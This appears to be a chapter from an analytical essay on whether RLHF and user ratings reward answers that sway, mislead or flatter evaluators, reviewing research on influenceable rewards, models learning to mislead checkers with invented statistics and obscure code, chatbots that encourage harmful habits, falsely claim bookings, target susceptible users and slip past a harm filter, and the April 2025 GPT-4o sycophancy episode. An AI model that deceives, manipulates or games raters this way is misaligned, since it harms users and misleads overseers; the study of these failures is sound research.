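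### Why 12.9 points doesn't mean 13% of labels

In the experiments on British policy, a conversation with an AI model moved opinion by 12.9 points out of 100. A shift of this size would not necessarily change about 13% of labels.

Like average retention, the figure doesn't show how the change is spread across people. A shift changes a label only if it changes which answer scores higher. Suppose an evaluator would have given A 70 points and B 60. An extra 12.9 points for B reverses the choice. If A would have got 90, the same shift doesn't affect the choice. The same average effect could therefore change every label, if all evaluators were in the first position, or none, if all were in the second.

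In the Bradley–Terry model, too, the effect of a given sway on the better answer's win rate depends on how far that answer leads. A sway of 1.5 units lowers the win rate by 35 percentage points when the lead is 1 unit, but by only 6 points when the lead is 4 units.

The control group in the persuasion experiments heard no case for the policy, so the result includes the persuader's full effect. When an evaluator compares two chatbot answers, both may be persuasive, and persuasion affects the choice only to the extent that one is more persuasive than the other.

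The 48% of opponents who ended up supporting the position changed their minds about policies, not about which answer was better. To measure how many labels persuasion reverses, researchers would have to show evaluators the same pair of answers with and without the persuasive feature and compare their choices.

### Rewards that a system can influence

The medicine example involved two fixed answers. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what an AI system should be expected to do when its actions can change the person who scores those actions.

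Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the system takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and it tries to maximize the total reward. The function that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call this model a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process.

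Somebody now has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. A natural choice is to score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*:

total = *R*_θ₀(step 0) + *R*_θ₁(step 1) + *R*_θ₂(step 2) + …

Letting a person score each moment as they live through it sounds respectful, but it gives the system two ways to raise the total score. It can do things the person already values, or it can change the person into someone who gives higher scores. The total doesn't show which of these happened.

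In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the running total after one, two and three steps is −100, 0 and +100. For any task longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

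In this example, Bob goes back to his original preferences if the system does nothing for a single step. The optimist's first two premises, that the effect fades and that people return to their own views, are therefore true of Bob. He still never recovers, because the system gets more reward by renewing the influence than by letting it fade. Real chatbots may not be able to do the same to real people, but fading alone doesn't remove the incentive to renew the influence.

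Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where influence permanently moves the person from one to the other. If the task is long enough and the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system maximizing the real-time reward will influence the person. The proof assumes that the change is permanent, so it doesn't cover influence that fades.

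The incentive to influence a person can exist even if the person never wants the influence. In another of their examples, the person prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. In the changed state, they score being left alone at 25 and more influence at 20. But all the scores are higher in the changed state, so the system keeps the person there until the last step. The incentive arises because the real-time reward adds up scores from different states of mind as if they were on one scale.

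Ordinary training of chatbots on human feedback more closely matches what Carroll and colleagues call the *final reward*. An evaluator reads the whole answer, then judges it from the state of mind it has left them in. This is worse for Bob than the real-time reward. Because he scores the first conspiracy theory only after he has seen it, the system no longer has to get past an initial −100, and influencing him is rewarded in a single step.

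This is a formal version of the timing claim. For the comparison with chatbot training, Carroll and colleagues assume that evaluators start each new answer in the same state of mind, so nothing carries over from earlier answers. The incentive to sway evaluators remains, even though the effect lasts only from when they read an answer to when they rate it. In the earlier formula, *s* is the difference between the score an evaluator gives after reading the answer and the score they would have given if it had not swayed them. If users instead rated every turn of a conversation and the developer trained for the total, the objective would be closer to the real-time reward, and an early answer could raise the total by making the user rate later answers more generously.

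Limiting a system to short-term goals removes some of these incentives but not all. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to accept Bob's −100 under the real-time reward. But clickbait earns reward in one step, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for users losing trust in its recommendations.

There is a serious objection to calling all this corruption. When we use the word *sway*, we assume that an answer has a quality apart from the evaluator's changed opinion of it, and that the evaluator judges better with a clear head. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can't be settled mathematically. If the same numbers are interpreted differently, the influence can look desirable, as when a teacher introduces someone to a subject they didn't expect to like. The medicine example avoids the difficulty because one of the answers is false. For advice about how to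 live, it may be unclear whether the person's judgment before or after the conversation should take precedence.

The models are also very simple. Carroll and colleagues use them to identify an incentive by working out which policy would earn the most reward, but training might never find that policy.

Another of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, the *initial reward*, is relevant to stored labels, and they consider it a possible reading of ordinary reward modeling. A developer learns a person's reward function once, at the beginning, and then trains a system to maximize it. If the developer learned it from the original Bob, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the time, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovers by chance, the best policy under the stored reward is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist again.

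## Evidence that training rewards outputs for winning the rating

Researchers can calculate which policy would earn the most reward, but they need experiments to find out whether training produces it. They have run such experiments with paid evaluators and with simulated users, and OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with a version of ChatGPT it had already released.

An output can win undeserved approval by changing the evaluator's opinion through persuasion, by misinforming them, for instance with invented evidence for a wrong answer, or by pleasing them without changing their opinion, as flattery does. Studies of how quickly attitude change fades mostly measured persuasion. An evaluator may stay misinformed until somebody supplies the facts, whereas the pleasure of a compliment could fade within an hour.

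### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check work that a model produced before and after RLHF. This is early evidence from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards.

The models did two kinds of task. In the first, they chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for their choice. In the second, they wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers had a reliable way to check both. Several people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and the programming problems had about 34 tests each on average, all of which a program had to pass to count as correct.

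Training didn't use this answer key. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They saw that evaluators wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

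The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

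| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

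(The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The first two columns of results also allow a rough estimate of which outputs received the extra approvals. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the change in approval would equal the increase in wrong outputs approved minus the increase in correct outputs rejected, and the change in the error rate would equal the sum of the two. For the programs, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For the questions with the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per hundred outputs but also rejected about 5 more correct ones. The arguments in these answers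 seem to have made evaluators worse at judging in general, as well as more generous.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, not just for a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key and had people judge a sample of 160 problems. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

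Evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, models arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their fabrications more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because a "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the answer key. The program from before RLHF passed 58% of the answer key's tests and was easier to recognize as wrong.

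These evaluators had no prior opinion about the passage or the program, and the output gave them a false one. It isn't clear what it would mean for that opinion to fade. Someone who has wrongly concluded that a program works may forget about it by next week, but they still won't know where the bug is.

### Was the training realistic?

The experiment's importance depends on whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Wen and colleagues called the effect unintended because they never instructed or deliberately trained the models to mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the setup had left the models little to learn except how to mislead.

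The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut each one off after roughly 480. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models were given none of the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and wrote a justification for it.

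They then repaired one of the three setups, the questions with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% throughout the original run.

That is strong evidence against reading the original figures as typical of RLHF. When a model can earn reward by being right, training may well make it right more often. However, missing text alone can't account for the difference. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full passages again but kept their other changes, the pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, although accuracy stayed close to chance. Their definition of the problem is also narrow because it requires correctness to fall. It would exclude a model that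 became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat, even though that is roughly what Wen and colleagues mainly found.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. But they found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also judge with limited information.

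This defense has some merit. Most people need more than ten minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators had three. The reward model's position was more extreme, but it resembles that of an evaluator who can't check an answer, when even slight persuasion can decide which answer wins. The original experiment is decent evidence about that case, but it provides little evidence about training in which evaluators or reward models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

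*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same combination of higher ratings and less honest language as Wen and colleagues. It compared a model before and after RLHF on a set of shopping conversations, among other tests. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (true statements chosen to give a false impression). The result doesn't show how often a better-informed reward would produce the same behavior.

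### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Carroll and Williams had earlier led a study of user feedback, which the opening section used to illustrate the training loop.

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

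| Conversation | What the trained chatbot did | Why simulated users approved |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, talks to a chatbot therapist | Encouraged the habit and left out its costs | It pleased them |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Claimed to have made the booking, or talked the user out of it | It misinformed them, or changed their minds about the trip |
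| A user wonders whether to try something risky | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it | It persuaded them, and the experience was pleasant |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their own view | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view | It pleased them |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original chatbot had shown hardly any of it outside the conversations about risky choices. The training method only selects the best-rated of the replies the chatbot happens to give, and has no special means of finding new strategies. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were evidently enough to start the harmful behavior. The researchers saw similar behavior when they trained models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

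The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so it's unsurprising that those users rewarded bad replies. In the conversations about risky choices, they also made harmful choices turn out well, which they admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would give such ratings, only that a fairly simple training method can find and exploit them if people do.

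#### Why short-sighted users are enough

Williams and colleagues give several reasons why real users might give unreliable ratings. Some people like having their opinions confirmed, others can't see what the chatbot did, and a few may want to encourage harmful behavior. Users' myopia, mentioned in the opening section, is the reason closest to the timing claim. Williams and colleagues argue that current training methods make it worse by maximizing only short-term outcomes.

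In the failed booking example, users would probably discover the false claim eventually, as the researchers note, perhaps when they arrive at a hotel that has no reservation for them. By then, they have already pressed thumbs-up. Their values and opinions don't have to change, and the rating is the same whether the false belief lasts for weeks or only until the confirmation email fails to arrive.

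Earlier authors had used the term *feedback tampering* for manipulating users into giving higher ratings. Williams and colleagues preferred *feedback gaming* because "tampering" suggested a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as a change of values, which most of their examples didn't involve. Training on conversations of up to 10 turns did not significantly increase harmful behavior compared with training on one or two turns, but the researchers attributed this to unstable training and expect the result to change with better methods.

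#### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers split the users in the therapy conversations into a susceptible group and a resistant group, whose ratings favored sound advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes some chatbots keep about the people they talk to. The profiles of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

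Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This gets around one of the protections described earlier, that an odd preference in 2% of the labels would hardly affect a reward model that learned a single score for each type of answer. A policy that can tell users apart can give each group the answers that group rewards, and nearly every label from the susceptible group is bad.

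The chatbot can also learn to target susceptible users from a hint unrelated to gullibility. In a further experiment with equal numbers of both groups, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and resistant users liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use that difference. When the opening messages and profiles were identical, it could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with resistant ones.

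Targeting of this kind is mainly a danger with user ratings. A model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on contractors in general. The exception is when contractors talk to the model and reveal something about themselves.

#### Why the countermeasures only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the problem. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people or agree with them), so those tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on these tests than the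 original model.

The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, the filter could stop the chatbot from learning to claim a successful booking, but the chatbot instead learned to deceive users more subtly, by raising doubts about whether they should travel at all. The filter often missed these replies, even though the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the booking error.

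Encouragingly, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, and it didn't share a user's wish to hear good news. A newer model might catch many of the others. But such a filter removes only what it flags as harmful, and any unearned approval it misses still counts as a reward.

### Do real users reward such answers?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap left by the simulations by studying real users' conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. In some, Claude confirmed users' theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

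Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher in tests on artificial prompts.

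This supports the assumption that Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulated users, but it is only a correlation among people who chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they also consider that people may have a stable wish to defer. In that case, waiting for users to return to their own views wouldn't change the rating, because they want to defer. The study doesn't show that training on these thumbs-up ratings made Claude behave this way.

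In the individual conversations, users were sometimes misinformed, pleased or persuaded. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. But some users sent a message that Claude had written, then came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They had recovered their own judgment, at least about the message.

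### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably eager to please. Within days of releasing it, OpenAI published a brief account of what went wrong, followed by a longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its stored memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

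OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely contributor but haven't been shown to be the only cause.

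Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in such a trial.

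Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

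In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second account, the company said it would be willing to block future releases because of testers' impressions, even when the quantitative results looked good.

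#### What each side can claim

The episode shows that a distortion in the feedback signal can get through an entire development process even if no one stays persuaded for a month. Real users' ratings helped to train the model, and other real users' ratings helped to approve it. Those ratings outweighed the concerns of the people who noticed something odd before the release.

An optimist can point out that OpenAI began withdrawing the faulty version only about three days after its full release. People recognized the problem, complained, and got the old model back. Some of the evidence that alerted OpenAI was user feedback, so the signal could still be repaired.

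Both are right about what happened, but the speed of the correction doesn't support the optimist's argument about fading. On the earlier illustrative curve for political opinions, about 93% of an effect remains after two days. If the users who liked the new version had been persuaded in that way, most of them would still have been persuaded on Sunday. Perhaps the novelty of being flattered wore off much faster than a political opinion does. Or perhaps the complaints came from people who had never liked the new version, and so didn't depend on any effect fading.

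It also helped that the flattery was easy to recognize and that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. A model that gave slightly overconfident medical advice might not have caused an outcry in one weekend. Restoring the old version fixed the product but didn't correct the ratings already collected, and OpenAI doesn't say in either account whether it removed or re-weighted them.

Most users who rated the new version highly were probably just pleased with it. A chatbot that validates doubts and fuels anger could also have changed what some people believed or did, but OpenAI published no measurements of users' attitudes.

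### Nobody asked the evaluators again

In these cases, no one followed the same evaluators to find out whether their judgment recovered. Wen and colleagues sensibly made sure that no evaluator saw the same problem twice, because people might judge it better the second time, but this meant they couldn't measure the improvement that the optimist expects. Williams and colleagues used language models as users, and these don't go on thinking about a conversation after it ends. OpenAI reported only the overall results of its user trial, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed conversations one at a time. Liang and colleagues did ask the same shoppers for a second rating, but only after showing them how the advice had turned out.

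Researchers could start with the question-answering task, bringing Wen and colleagues' evaluators back after a week and giving them the same passage, question and two answers, but without the model's argument. If the persuasion has faded by then, many evaluators who had approved a wrong answer should now choose the right one. A second group would have to answer the same questions without ever having seen the argument, since a fresh look at the passage could improve anyone's judgment. Any remaining gap between the two groups would be the effect of persuasion that had lasted the week.

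## Whether repeated exposure makes up for fading

The follow-up experiment just described would keep evaluators away from the persuasive argument for a week, but someone who uses a chatbot every day has no such break. According to the renewal claim, each conversation makes up for the attitude change that has faded since the last one. That claim is much harder to test than the timing claim.

### Two kinds of re-exposure

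Suppose an evaluator rates one answer every morning, and each answer sways them in a way that wears off completely by lunchtime. The hundredth label is then as distorted as the first, even though no sway carries over from one day to the next. This kind of repeated exposure affects the labels only in the way the timing claim describes, because each rating is recorded before that day's sway fades.

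In the other kind, carry-over, Monday's answer still sways the evaluator somewhat when they read Tuesday's. Carry-over does depend on retention. It could make Tuesday's label worse than Monday's, and it could keep the evaluator from ever being clear-headed enough to notice that Monday's label was wrong.

Carry-over affects a comparison between two answers only if it favors one of them. General goodwill towards a chatbot cancels out when an evaluator compares two of its answers, but not when they give a single answer a thumbs-up. However, an evaluator who has read a hundred confident answers may have come to see confidence as a sign of expertise, and would then mark down the next answer that hedges.

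### How carry-over would add up

The simplest model of accumulation has two quantities. Each exposure adds an amount of sway *s*, and a share *r* of whatever sway is present survives until the next exposure. Just after the first exposure, the level is *s*. Just after the second it is *s* + *rs*, and after the third it is *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*. The sum keeps growing, but by less each time, and it approaches

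level just after an exposure = *s* / (1 − *r*)

At that level, the amount that fades between two exposures is exactly *s*, which the next exposure puts back.

For political opinions, about 39% of an effect was left after a month. With one persuasive conversation a month, the total effect would therefore level off at 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6 times the effect of a single conversation. At the same rate of fading, about 80% is left after a week, so with weekly conversations the total would level off at about 5 times a single effect.

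The optimist will care more about the lowest level, just before the next exposure, because the evaluator's judgment is clearest then. This level equals *r* times the highest level. With monthly exposure, it is about 0.6 times the effect of a single exposure, so the evaluator partly recovers. With weekly exposure, it is about 4 times that effect, so even at their lowest level, weekly users would be far more swayed than someone who had just finished their first conversation.

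If a single conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, the formula predicts that weekly conversations would eventually move it by an implausible 65 points. Daily conversations would move it by more than 400, which is impossible. The formula produces these figures because it assumes a constant rate of fading, no limit to how far a person can move, and no growing resistance.

Replacing the constant rate with a more realistic one makes the problem worse. In the earlier illustrative curve, 14% of each effect is permanent. Because these permanent parts add up, the level never settles. With monthly exposure, it would reach 2.9 times a single effect after a year and 9.6 times after five years.

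The other two assumptions are therefore the ones to drop. To add a ceiling, suppose each exposure moves people a quarter of the remaining distance to the furthest point they could reach. To add resistance instead, suppose each exposure has only 80% of the force of the one before. Both numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on these assumptions. The table gives the level just after a weekly exposure, as a multiple of a single effect:

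| Assumption | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 10 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, no resistance | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Resistance | 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

With a ceiling, sway builds to a moderate level and stays there, whereas with resistance it builds at first and then fades. The two patterns look almost the same after four weeks, so even a perfectly precise month-long experiment could fail to tell them apart.

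### Reading the same side twice

Before chatbots, political scientists tried to measure how much the effects of partisan news accumulate with repeated exposure. In November 2017, one team began a three-wave survey of 7,385 Americans, with about a week between waves. In the first wave, participants read a short article in favor of legalizing marijuana attributed to MSNBC, one against it attributed to Fox News, or one about grocery shopping. In the second wave, the researchers assigned some participants another article and let others choose one. In the third wave, participants only gave their opinions.

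The Fox article made opinions more conservative by 0.13 standard deviations compared with the grocery article. The effect was about the same a week later and was 0.21 in the third wave. These participants had chosen their own article in the second wave, which could have reinforced or weakened the effect. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

Two further experiments in 2021, on breaking up large technology companies, exposed participants only once and so measured persistence more directly. After a pro-breakup video from MSNBC, participants wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies than the control group did, and a week later the difference was 0.23. With MSNBC articles, the difference rose from 0.17 to 0.24. After a week, the effect of opposing Fox articles had almost vanished, and the effect of a Fox video was no longer distinguishable from zero.

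To measure accumulation, the researchers returned to the first experiment and compared people who had read the same outlet's article in both waves with people who had read it only in the second. They found no reliable difference, but the estimates were so imprecise that this is little evidence either way. Reading Fox in both waves could have had anywhere from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of reading it once. The simple formula's prediction of 1.8 times for two weekly exposures is well within that range, but so is no accumulation at all.

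The estimates were imprecise because the design divided participants among nine combinations of first and second article, none with more than 148 people. The researchers calculated that even if a second article were as persuasive as the first, a simpler experiment with three groups would need about 12,000 people to detect the difference. If the second article had less effect, which they considered more likely, the experiment would need more. They concluded that experiments of a realistic size can't show how the effects of partisan news accumulate without strong modeling assumptions.

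Their conclusion may not extend to chatbots. The required sample shrinks with the square of the effect, so a treatment three times as strong as the Fox article would need about 1,350 people. Several of the AI persuasion experiments had more participants than that. An experiment could probably test for accumulation directly by randomly assigning people to one persuasive conversation or several, and measuring everyone at the same time after the last one.

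### Learning to distrust the persuader

When people deal with the same persuader several times, they also form an opinion of the persuader. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, observed this over a single quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner as they answered, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, a random draw determined whether the partner argued for the right or wrong answer. Human partners earned money for persuading participants.

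On the first question, Claude's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the human persuaders' rate. It then fell by about 1 point per question, while the humans' rate stayed flat. In a second experiment, the success rate of another model, DeepSeek v3, fell by 0.8 points per question.

The decline was concentrated in questions where the model argued for the wrong answer, so participants were evidently not just getting tired of the chatbot. For Claude, the rate fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right one.

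Participants who took the quiz alone gave the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Those whom Claude tried to mislead averaged about 46%, and the trend implies a fall from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. By this rough calculation, Claude's influence, measured as the excess over 30%, shrank from about 23 points to 9. If the trend is accurate, more than half of that influence disappeared in a single sitting.

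Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in cases where Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the participant had remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such an experience, participants went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The drop is more likely to reflect a loss of trust, after participants caught the model being wrong, than a tendency for stubborn people to remain confident. Stubbornness should have reduced the human persuaders' success in the same way, but their success rate barely moved (60.0% to 59.1%). The analysis was exploratory, though, and participants had been told that their partner's input might not be helpful, which probably made them more alert.

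#### When nobody tells people the right answer

People need to know something about a subject to catch a persuader in an error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people know too little to catch errors. Their participants, mostly psychology students, first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They got only about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions, one after another, with an assistant built on GPT-4.5.

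In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how often the assistant won the final argument:

| Final question | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
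|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure of | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The figures for unsure participants come from two separate experiments, one with feedback and one without. Those for confident participants come from a third, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. These participants had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure of their answer. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of them to change it. With feedback, it persuaded 21%, which is not reliably more than the roughly 3% expected to switch by chance.

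Feedback protected people well against an assistant that was always wrong, at least when they were confident to begin with. When they were unsure, the assistant still misled or redirected 61% of them, even though they had just watched it fail four times.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. In the experiment with unsure participants, people said that the bad assistant had made more mistakes than the good one, but they followed its advice just as often.

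This result differs from that of the quiz experiment, in which people became more resistant, but the quiz questions were easier. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so participants had a better chance of recognizing a false argument. The experiment without feedback was also too small to rule out a similar decline. A fall of 1.6 points per question adds up to about 6 points over five conversations, and only 35 people in that experiment had the assistant that was always wrong.

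The table also shows that feedback can make people easier to mislead. Among confident participants, the assistant was most persuasive when they knew it had been right four times. It talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. They had good reason to trust it, and they still trusted it on the one question where it was wrong.

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5 and participants recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The assistant won the final argument 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. Human advisors gained almost nothing from a perfect record. Across the experiments, people tended to trust the assistant from the start, and feedback mostly reduced this trust or left it unchanged. An exploratory comparison suggested that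 a good record could also increase trust, with the assistant's success rate rising from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the last.

This kind of carry-over differs from the sway in the formula. An always-honest assistant can build it up without misleading anyone, and people can be right about the earlier answers even if it never fades. Ordinary chatbots are much more like the assistant with the good record than the one that was always wrong. An evaluator who has found many of a chatbot's answers correct will reasonably check the next one less carefully, which makes a persuasive mistake more likely to get a good label.

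### Several weeks with the same chatbot

All of these conversations took place in one sitting, apart from the news surveys. A few researchers have followed people who used a chatbot for days or weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) comes closest to showing how a feedback label changes with repeated use. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by adjusting the internal activations of its underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. Each participant used the same version throughout.

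After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

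In terms of the earlier table, this looks like resistance, not build-up, because people enjoyed the chatbot's friendliness less over time even though they encountered it every day. A developer who used the ratings from after four weeks would still be rewarding warmth, but one who used only first conversations would be rewarding it almost three times as much. Kirk and colleagues likewise note that training typically relies on preferences from single interactions, which overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

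Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones at the start or the end. Evaluators may therefore be less easily swayed by warmth when asked how helpful an answer was than when asked whether they liked it, but a thumbs-up can reflect either judgment.

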